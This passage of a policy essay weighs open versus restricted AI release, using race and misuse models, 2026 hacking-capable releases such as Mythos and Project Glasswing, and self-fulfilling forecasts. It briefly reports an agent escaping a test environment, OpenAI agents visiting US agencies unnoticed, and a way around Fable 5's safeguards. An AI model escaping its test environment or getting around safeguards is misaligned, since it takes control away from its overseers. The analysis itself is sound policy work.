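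Customers can lose access at any moment to a model that runs on a company's servers. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the order forced the company to disable both models for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions after a dispute that lasted weeks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Any customers relying on those models to monitor Anthropic or the government would have lost them during that time. Companies also cut off customers without a government order. In August 2025, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's programming tool, as *Could internal model transparency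 tame the AI race?* recounts.

A company can also leave access open but make it slow or scarce. *Parker Whitfill's Quick takes* notes that developers could limit outsiders' use of a model if they need the compute for their own research agents. Suppose a developer keeps 30% of its compute for itself and divides the rest equally among 100 million customers. Everyone has the same model, but the developer can run it about 43 million times as much as any one customer can. A government or a large company could buy far more than an equal share, so wide access would mainly help big organisations counterbalance one another.

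Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer cannot withdraw or ration it, but the best open-weight models are months behind the frontier. The public can therefore use nearly the best model on a company's terms, or an older model on its own terms. A law could improve the company's terms by requiring companies to reserve some compute for outside buyers and to get a court order before cutting off access for an auditor, a legislature or a rival.

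## The case that rapid public release makes the world less safe

Opponents of rapid public release accept many of its benefits but worry about a few enormous harms that those benefits could not make up for. They think release gives dangerous abilities to people who will misuse them, nobody can take back a published model, and competition makes developers careless and rival countries nervous. Some conclude that a few careful organisations should hold the strongest models, which would concentrate power deliberately.

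### A few dangerous users among many

Suppose N people can use a model, each has a chance p of attempting a catastrophe in a given year, and each attempt has a chance s of succeeding. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

N × p × s.

If a billion people use a model, one in a hundred million tries to start a pandemic each year, and 1% of attempts succeed, we should expect 10⁹ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻² = 0.1 pandemics a year, or one every ten years. A better model that raised the chance of success to 5% would mean one every two years. These numbers are invented, but the expected number of pandemics doesn't fall when the model helps more of its other users. The benefits to honest users can easily outweigh the losses from ordinary fraud, but the harm from a single pandemic might outweigh all of those benefits.

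One reply is that some attackers would succeed without the model, so only the increase in the success rate, s, counts. If 0.8% of attempts would have succeeded anyway, raising the rate to 1% adds one pandemic every fifty years. Another reply is that society can lower s, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Withholding a model helps only until attackers can get an equally good one. At one pandemic every two years, a six-month delay prevents a quarter of a pandemic on average, plus any that defenders' work during the delay prevents.

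Nobody knows p, and researchers can't measure s directly without doing something dangerous, but they can test whether AI helps people with harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices. About 5% of those with language models completed the full set of core tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet, but the difference was not statistically significant. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated a roughly 1.4-fold improvement, though the data were also compatible with no improvement.

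The trial is good evidence that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for novices in mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far more capable, or about attackers who already have laboratory training.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A mistaken release of weights does harm for longer because a company can withdraw a model from its own servers but can't recall published weights. If a model causes on average one catastrophe every two years and the company withdraws it after a month, the expected number of catastrophes is about 0.04. If the company has published the weights and defences take four years to catch up, the expected number is two. When the risk is uncertain, developers have good reason to wait, since they can still publish next year what they withhold today.

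However, withdrawing a model works only if its weights haven't leaked, as the weights of Meta's LLaMA did. A published model may also become less dangerous over time, as people repair the weaknesses it can exploit. Supporters of open weights can add that concentrated power might be irreversible too. If withholding models let a small group entrench itself, publishing them later might not undo that.

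### Racing to release

Competition may also lead developers to cut testing short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety S between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − S wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winning AI works with probability equal to the winner's S and otherwise causes a disaster.

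A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, neither knows anyone's capability, and both choose the same S. Each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth S − S(1 − e) = Se, so the team gains εSe/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

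Se/μ = 1/2, so S = μ/(2e).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(2e), or zero if μ is at least 2e. With e = 1 and μ = 0.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions, but then either could gain by taking slightly fewer.

| Version of the example | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 0.5 | 75% |
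| Enmity falls to 0.5 | 50% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 1) | 50% |
| A third team joins | 83% |
| Both teams know each other's capability | 83% |

The last row is surprising. When the teams know how far apart they are, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, and the average lead is small.

The result depends on there being a single prize for the team that finishes first. Each team also chooses its level of safety once and can't respond to what its rival does. But AI companies today sell new models every few months, and one that releases a faulty model may lose customers to a more careful rival. These assumptions fit an intelligence explosion better, because the first company to automate AI research might gain a lead that nobody could close.

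*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a model in which two firms can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the best AI model is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that ends their profits. They race if the risk is low, but if it is high they keep pace with safety research without any government forcing them to. At risk levels in between, they may do either, because each firm's best choice depends on what the other does.

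In the simplest version, the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety research. Profits grow at rate h when both firms race, and at gh when they slow down to match safety research, which advances at a fraction g of full speed. Racing therefore adds (1 − g)h to growth, and the firms do better by slowing down only if the yearly risk exceeds that amount. If h is 20% and g is a half, they would accept a disaster risk of up to 10% a year. The public would not accept that risk, but the firms in this model care only about their own profits.

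*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simplified game with the same structure, in which two players each choose between always playing safe and always playing unsafe. Both play unsafe when the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and both play safe when it is above 92%. Between those values, either outcome is stable.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), estimates how much a race might speed up AI development. In its main example, three labs go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Holding all three to the same limit on the share of compute they spend on research would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. Making every lab spend a quarter of its compute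 on safety, without limiting speed, would cut it only to 54%. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these figures illustrate a mechanism rather than predict the actual risk.

These models support slowing the race between developers more than keeping AI systems from the public. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Frequent release would make hiding harder. Their finding is the opposite of the 2013 result about information because the firms in their model can react to each other.

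Gan even finds that if every lab immediately published all its capability research, none could get ahead, so they would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated. Gan acknowledges that real labs publish late and keep some research private. The model also leaves out the extra misuse that publication could cause, because the only catastrophe it includes is a loss of control over AI.

### Rival countries and pre-emptive attack

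A country that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage from AI might attack before that happens. Suppose it thinks the rival will gain such an advantage with probability q, which would cost it D, and that an attack costs K and prevents the advantage with probability z. Attacking is worthwhile if

z × q × D > K.

If D is 100, K is 8 and z is a half, the country holds back when q is 10%, because the expected benefit of attacking is 5, which is less than K. When q is 20%, the expected benefit is 10, so the country attacks. A rumour that raises q this much is enough to cause an attack, even if the rival's AI hasn't changed.

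In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. They expect any country that tries to dominate AI to face sabotage, from covert interference and cyberattacks up to strikes on its data centres. If every country expected this, none would have much to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

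Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that countries can't observe one another's progress as reliably as deterrence requires. A country might miss a breakthrough or attack over one that hasn't happened. Even a successful strike might only delay the rival, because destroying chips doesn't destroy knowledge of how to train the model. The country under attack might also retaliate against targets other than data centres.

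Public release could make such an attack more or less likely. Selling each new model soon after building it shows other countries roughly what a developer has, and publishing the weights gives them the model itself, so they have less reason to fear a secret lead. But if release also speeds up the race, governments have less time to work out what a rival is doing before deciding whether to act. A secret national project might frighten rivals most, which weakens the claim that concentrating AI would make the world more stable.

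### Concentration as protection

Still, the misuse and racing arguments seem to favour concentration, because limiting the number of users reduces the number of potential attackers, and developers with fewer rivals are under less pressure to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues thought the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge. A single project could also delay release for as long as it liked.

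A single developer might be no more careful, because it could underestimate the danger or care more about power than safety. Competitors and outside researchers would also be less able to correct it. OpenAI didn't notice its own agents' visits to two US agencies until Transluce found them. If one project had the only powerful AI and kept it secret, nobody outside could make a discovery like that.

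People who control such a project also have a strong reason to keep control, because they would lose the most when the emergency ended. They would also be the ones to judge whether it had ended. Even if the founders were trustworthy, their successors might not be, since the position would attract people who want power.

A supporter could answer that a catastrophe would be worse than some abuse of power. Nobody has reliable estimates of these risks, but suppose a single project cut the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4% and raised the chance of permanent dictatorship from 2% to 10%. It would remove six percentage points of one risk and add eight of the other, so it would be worthwhile only if dictatorship were less than three-quarters as bad as the catastrophe.

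Laws could require the project to end on a fixed date, or give several countries a veto over it. But such limits work only if courts and other governments keep enough power to enforce them against the project. Protection is therefore a much stronger argument for restricting a few dangerous abilities than for giving one organisation control of all advanced AI.

### Delayed release and tiered access

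A developer can sell access to a model first, watch for misuse, and publish the weights later. For biology, waiting until a particular defence is in place would make more sense than waiting for a fixed period, because vaccines take far longer than software repairs. But one company's delay achieves little once another publishes an equally good model, and open-weight models were only about four months behind the frontier in early 2026.

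Tiered access would give the public a model that refuses dangerous biology requests and give approved laboratories the full version. Suppose the full version raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 10%. With a billion users and the same p as before, giving everyone the full version would lead to an expected one catastrophe a year. Limiting it to 10,000 approved users would reduce that to about 0.1 a year, almost all of it from the public version, with approved users contributing only 0.00001.

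This assumes that approved users are no more malicious than average and that the refusals work. A developer could make either assumption more likely to hold, but someone must still decide whom to approve. A company that makes the model and picks its users could favour its partners over independent critics, so it would be safer for an outside body to pick them and for rejected applicants to have a right of appeal. Anthropic used tiered access for hacking capabilities in Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a strong model to secure their software.

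### Agreed limits on pace

Developers could instead agree to slow down together. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits on their models' capability (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A lab would not pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

Pachocki suggested perplexity as a shared measure. It shows how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of eight. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

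Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power", so they want several labs under shared limits rather than a single lab. Shared limits could help distribute power, because other labs could catch up while the leader waited.

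Critics of rapid release argue that without shared rules, careful labs fall behind. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. But OpenAI's proposal for limits doesn't set a first limit, name an inspector or specify a penalty. In a comment on the post *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh for an opening proposal, but the rules are not yet specific enough for a lab to break them.

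Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He mainly objects that loss misses what models learn in later training. A limit based on loss would also be easy to game and would push labs to do more of that later training.

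Anthropic's data make the objection convincing. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026) reports in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* that three successive OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, all had a loss of about 0.90, while their scores on Anthropic's index of general capability rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A rule against a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. But Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside loss, so the two companies may not disagree much.

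Limiting the resources labs use for research might be harder to evade than limiting how high their models score. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose restricting the compute that companies use to improve AI. Companies would have an incentive to relabel this work as safety research, so the definition errs towards including too much. It excludes serving outside customers, partly because doing so spreads power. Under such a rule, a company could slow its research and still give the public wide access to its existing models.

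If labs agreed to slow down, someone would have to check that they did. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor these numbers. But METR could not publish most of its best evidence about Anthropic's acceleration, and rival labs might want to see more evidence before deciding whether to slow down.

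A limit also has to cover enough developers. When one lab slows down in Gan's model, its rivals slow only part of the way, so most of the benefit depends on a rule that binds everyone. An agreement among American labs would leave out Chinese developers, who are only months behind. A government agreement to include them looks unlikely for now. In early October, President Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

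## Restricted and open release of hacking-capable models in 2026

Hacking is the closest thing to a test of the arguments about release, because developers and attackers tried several kinds of access to AI models in 2026. Anthropic gave its strongest model only to organisations it selected, and OpenAI sold a somewhat weaker one to the public. Attackers used open-weight models or bought access to closed ones from illegal resellers.

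### Project Glasswing

On April 7, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it didn't plan to put the model on general sale. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven outside partners got it first: Apple; the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom; the networking and security companies Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

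The model soon found flaws faster than people could repair them. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Some partners repaired theirs quickly. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

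Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

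The 530 flaws include some that Anthropic reported unchecked, at maintainers' request. Maintainers had patched 14% of the serious flaws they knew about. Across flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance found confirmed repairs for 97 of 1,596 reports, or about 6%.

Anthropic points out that the usual 90-day repair period had only just begun, and that some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. But it accepts that maintainers are overloaded, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer fixing them one at a time would need about nine months to fix twenty.

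In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He objected that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since publishing them would help attackers. But without those details, outsiders have to take most of its figures on trust.

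### How far ahead Mythos was

Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, gives him some support. It treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills.

Epoch AI found a clear advance in exploitation when it combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes exploits, and compared the results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

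The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing also paid for a very large amount of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program whose developers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms overall and better judges which flaws matter. That could still be valuable, since repairs were limited by people's time.

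Other experts thought the reaction had gone too far. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but said that nobody knew enough about its real-world effects to justify the reaction.

By mid-May, outside tests suggested that OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). If those tests are right, Anthropic's lead over its closest rival lasted about five weeks. Google, another rival developer, was one of Anthropic's launch partners.

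Open-weight models probably took longer to match Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI put them six to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, which suggests that one would match it in October or November. That date is an extrapolation, and matching Mythos Preview may have taken longer because it was so far ahead of the trend.

### General sale without the hacking

On June 2, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it was admitting about 150 more organisations to the project. It expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

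A week later, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model anyway. Claude Fable 5 passes most requests about hacking or biology to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. An Anthropic executive told Fortune (2026) that the company had become more confident in its guardrails. Anthropic also refused the public almost all help with hacking, so it avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is helping defenders while refusing attackers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that vetted users could get the same model with fewer limits under the name Mythos 5.

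Three days after the release, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off both models. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders can't tell whether the order was justified.

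After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic kept the strongest hacking abilities restricted. On October 6 it opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes the earlier Mythos 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

### Attacks and repairs in the autumn

Attackers were using AI well before the autumn. On August 19, the NSA and FBI warned about AI-written scripts aimed at the controllers that run pumps and other industrial equipment (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*).

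Some attackers also used ARTEX, an open-source program released in July that directs AI agents to test a network's defences. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that people abused it within weeks. It disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8, but by then anyone could have a copy. A search of internet data up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers. ARTEX is not an AI model, but the count shows that removing the original copy of something already public can achieve little.

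*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes worrying bugs in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Researchers found the bugs in 2024 but couldn't exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a team at the security company Calif used AI to develop working exploits. The team told the foundation that maintains PHP, which released fixes on October 21.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers had used OpenAI and Google models, and that OpenAI said frontier AI had found the flaws before attackers did. If people already knew about the bugs in 2024, AI's main contribution was to show that they were dangerous. That fits Epoch AI's finding that the clearest advance was in exploitation.

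Word of the flaws leaked early. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The lack of mass attacks could mean either that the precautions worked or that the danger was smaller than people feared.

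On November 3, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, but officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The agency blamed freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses were new and ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The two statements are compatible if attackers were mostly using old weaknesses, such as a forgotten access key, rather than the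 flaws that AI had recently uncovered.

Japan's figures show a much sharper rise. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the total doesn't show how many, and one breach at a shared supplier can lead many customers to file reports.

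The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public warning issued on December 5, describes attacks since at least October on critical infrastructure around the world, including governments and police. The FBI calls AI "super intelligence" because a presidential order tells agencies to use that term (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. The FBI confirms that the attacks are widespread but gives no number of incidents, so the warning can't show how fast they are growing.

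### What each side can claim

The flaws that Mozilla and other partners repaired don't by themselves show that restricted release worked, because the partners could have made the same repairs if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone. The restriction helped only if it kept attackers from using the model in the meantime, and any attacks this prevented can't be counted. It also helped organisations with large engineering teams more than it helped volunteers, as expected from the argument about defence in an earlier section.

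Anthropic's own figures provide some good evidence for wide access. Business customers used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, compared with 97 confirmed repairs from Mythos's findings in open-source projects. The comparison favors Opus 4.7, because the businesses were fixing their own code and Anthropic doesn't say how serious the flaws were. Still, it suggests that a good model available to many people can lead to more repairs than a better model whose findings are left waiting to be fixed.

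The PHP flaws support a mixture of the two approaches. Researchers outside the leading AI companies found the exploits, which favors wide access to models. But they kept the details private while the maintainers worked on fixes, and the emergency began when those details became public. Keeping a particular flaw secret for a few months may often protect people better than withholding a whole model.

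The autumn attacks support the argument about misuse, but not the case for restricting Mythos in particular. The attacks increased from September, when open-weight models were probably still weaker than Mythos Preview. A wider release of Mythos was therefore probably not the cause, and a tighter restriction would probably not have prevented them. Glasswing's repairs would have done little to stop them either, because Glasswing fixed previously unknown flaws and the attackers used familiar weaknesses. Opponents of open weights can fairly say that cheap open models helped the attackers, but resold access to closed models helped them too. Keeping weights secret is therefore not enough without checks on who buys access.

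Some of the attacks might not have happened without AI, even though they weren't novel, because AI lets criminals try known techniques on more networks. If one network in a hundred has an old, unfixed weakness, a criminal who can examine 20 networks a month by hand will break into one about every five months. If AI agents let the same criminal examine 2,000 a month, that becomes 20 break-ins a month, without any new technique. The NCSC's finding that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent fits this pattern.

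One year of evidence can't establish which release policy is safer, because no one knows what would have happened if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI put on general sale. No catastrophe followed, but GPT-5.5 was weaker at writing exploits than Mythos Preview. Models, security spending and public attention to AI attacks also changed at the same time, and greater attention alone can lead victims to attribute more attacks to AI. A better test would compare break-ins at the organisations that joined Glasswing in April with those at similar organisations that joined in June.

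The evidence may also become outdated quickly. On December 1, the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a test with no deliberately planted flaw. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC called the result "a significant step up" and advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet. Attackers who could use such models might not have to rely on old weaknesses.

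### Who got protection first

Anthropic, a private company, decided which organisations could use the strongest tool available to look for flaws in their own systems. Its eleven launch partners are all American and include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services sell Anthropic's models. A good argument for starting with them is that billions of people use their software, so a single repair can protect all of those users. But a company choosing on the public's behalf might have made a different list. Anthropic acknowledged in June that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented in the first group, and then added more organisations from those industries. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

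Axios reported in May that large companies and governments around the world were clamouring for access to Mythos and OpenAI's equivalent so they could see what attackers would soon be able to do. After the June expansion, about 200 organisations had access, while Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands would eventually need the best tools. Organisations without access benefited when a partner repaired software they used, but they couldn't search their own systems with the same model.

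The US government then also decided who could use Mythos 5. Its order cut off foreign nationals ten days after Anthropic announced new partners in more than 15 countries. When officials began to relax the order, they first approved a limited group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to GovConWire. Foreign hospitals and water companies had even less influence over this decision than over Anthropic's, because they could at least apply to Anthropic.

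Several proposals would make such choices less arbitrary. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually run projects like Glasswing. In June it asked for a transparent legal process for blocking unsafe releases. A person familiar with its talks told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was working with the government on a policy for future cases. Leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, discussed a "trusted-partner" arrangement for access to American models, according to a Reuters report cited in VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. This arrangement would help allied governments but might leave out most of the world.

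An independent body that chose who could use hacking-capable models would also need control over the list of unrepaired flaws, or much of the power would stay with the developer. On May 22, Anthropic had not yet told software maintainers about 827 confirmed flaws that it estimated to be serious. It was trying to report them as quickly as possible, but until it did, it knew how to attack widely used software in ways the maintainers didn't know about. A less scrupulous company could sell that knowledge, and a government could demand it in secret.

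## How a forecast can change its own outcome

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it expected attackers to misuse a model so good at hacking. If the restriction prevented attacks, Anthropic's forecast turned out wrong partly because Anthropic acted on it. Forecasts about who will control AI can change outcomes in the same way on a larger scale, because companies, governments and voters act on what they expect.

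### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it come true. In his parable, set in 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound bank is insolvent, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because no bank can repay everyone at once. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof. Merton called this a "reign of error".

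Forecasting a natural event, such as the return of Halley's comet, doesn't affect the event. But two nations that both think war is inevitable may each arm against the other until war breaks out. In a footnote, Merton called the opposite a "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true.

Merton's definition covers only beliefs that start out false. More broadly, a forecast is self-fulfilling if believing it makes its outcome more likely, and self-defeating if believing it makes the outcome less likely. Either effect can be partial. A forecast that raises the chance of AI concentrating power from 10% to 30% is self-fulfilling even if that concentration never happens.

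### Forecasts that stay right after publication

Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability p, people react, and the true probability becomes f(p). The forecast is still right after publication only if

p = f(p).

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people would respond to any public economic forecast with enough authority and so invalidate it. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and Herbert Simon's paper on election forecasts from the same year proved that some forecast will still come true after people respond to it, provided the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. This means that a tiny change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

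*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the proof. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1. The difference f(p) − p is therefore zero or positive at p = 0, and zero or negative at p = 1. If f is continuous, the difference must be zero at some p from 0 to 1.

We can learn little about how people react from the consistent forecast alone. Two invented examples have the same consistent forecast, 0.25, but opposite reactions. In the first, f(p) = 0.10 + 0.6p, perhaps because investors and engineers favor the companies they expect to win. In the second, f(p) = 0.40 − 0.6p, because voters who fear a concentrated outcome demand laws against it.

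| Published chance of a concentrated outcome | True chance if the forecast is self-fulfilling | True chance if the forecast is self-defeating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 45% | 37% | 13% |

The consistent forecast is 25% in both examples, but publishing 45% instead does harm in one and good in the other.

A consistent forecast may also be impossible to find. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know f, including how many people will believe the forecast. Nobody has measured f for any forecast about power over AI. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

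### When belief selects the outcome

Some reactions allow several consistent forecasts. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run, with

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so all three forecasts are consistent. The curve is roughly S-shaped, with a slope of 0.4 at 10%, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Where the slope is above 1, a small change in the forecast causes a larger change in the true probability.

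If the newspaper publishes 50%, the true chance is 47.6%, and if it keeps correcting its forecast to match, the forecast falls to 10%. If it starts at 70%, the true chance is 71.8%, and the same corrections raise the forecast to 90%. The bank is the same in both cases, and only what people believed at the start differs.

People's beliefs could also determine which outcome occurs in AI, if success depends on money, staff and allies that go to the expected winner. But this requires the outcome to react strongly to the forecast. If the slope of f is always below 1, only one forecast is consistent with the outcome it produces, and a mistaken belief can move the outcome only for as long as people hold it.

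The slope depends partly on whether people copy one another. Palacio-Vera calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and those who do the opposite "hermits". Depositors in a bank run are trackers, whereas drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits. A forecast becomes self-fulfilling when there are many trackers and self-defeating when there are many hermits. The same forecast can affect both kinds of people. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues describe some voters who move towards the party leading in the polls and others who move towards a party that is behind.

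### Performative prediction

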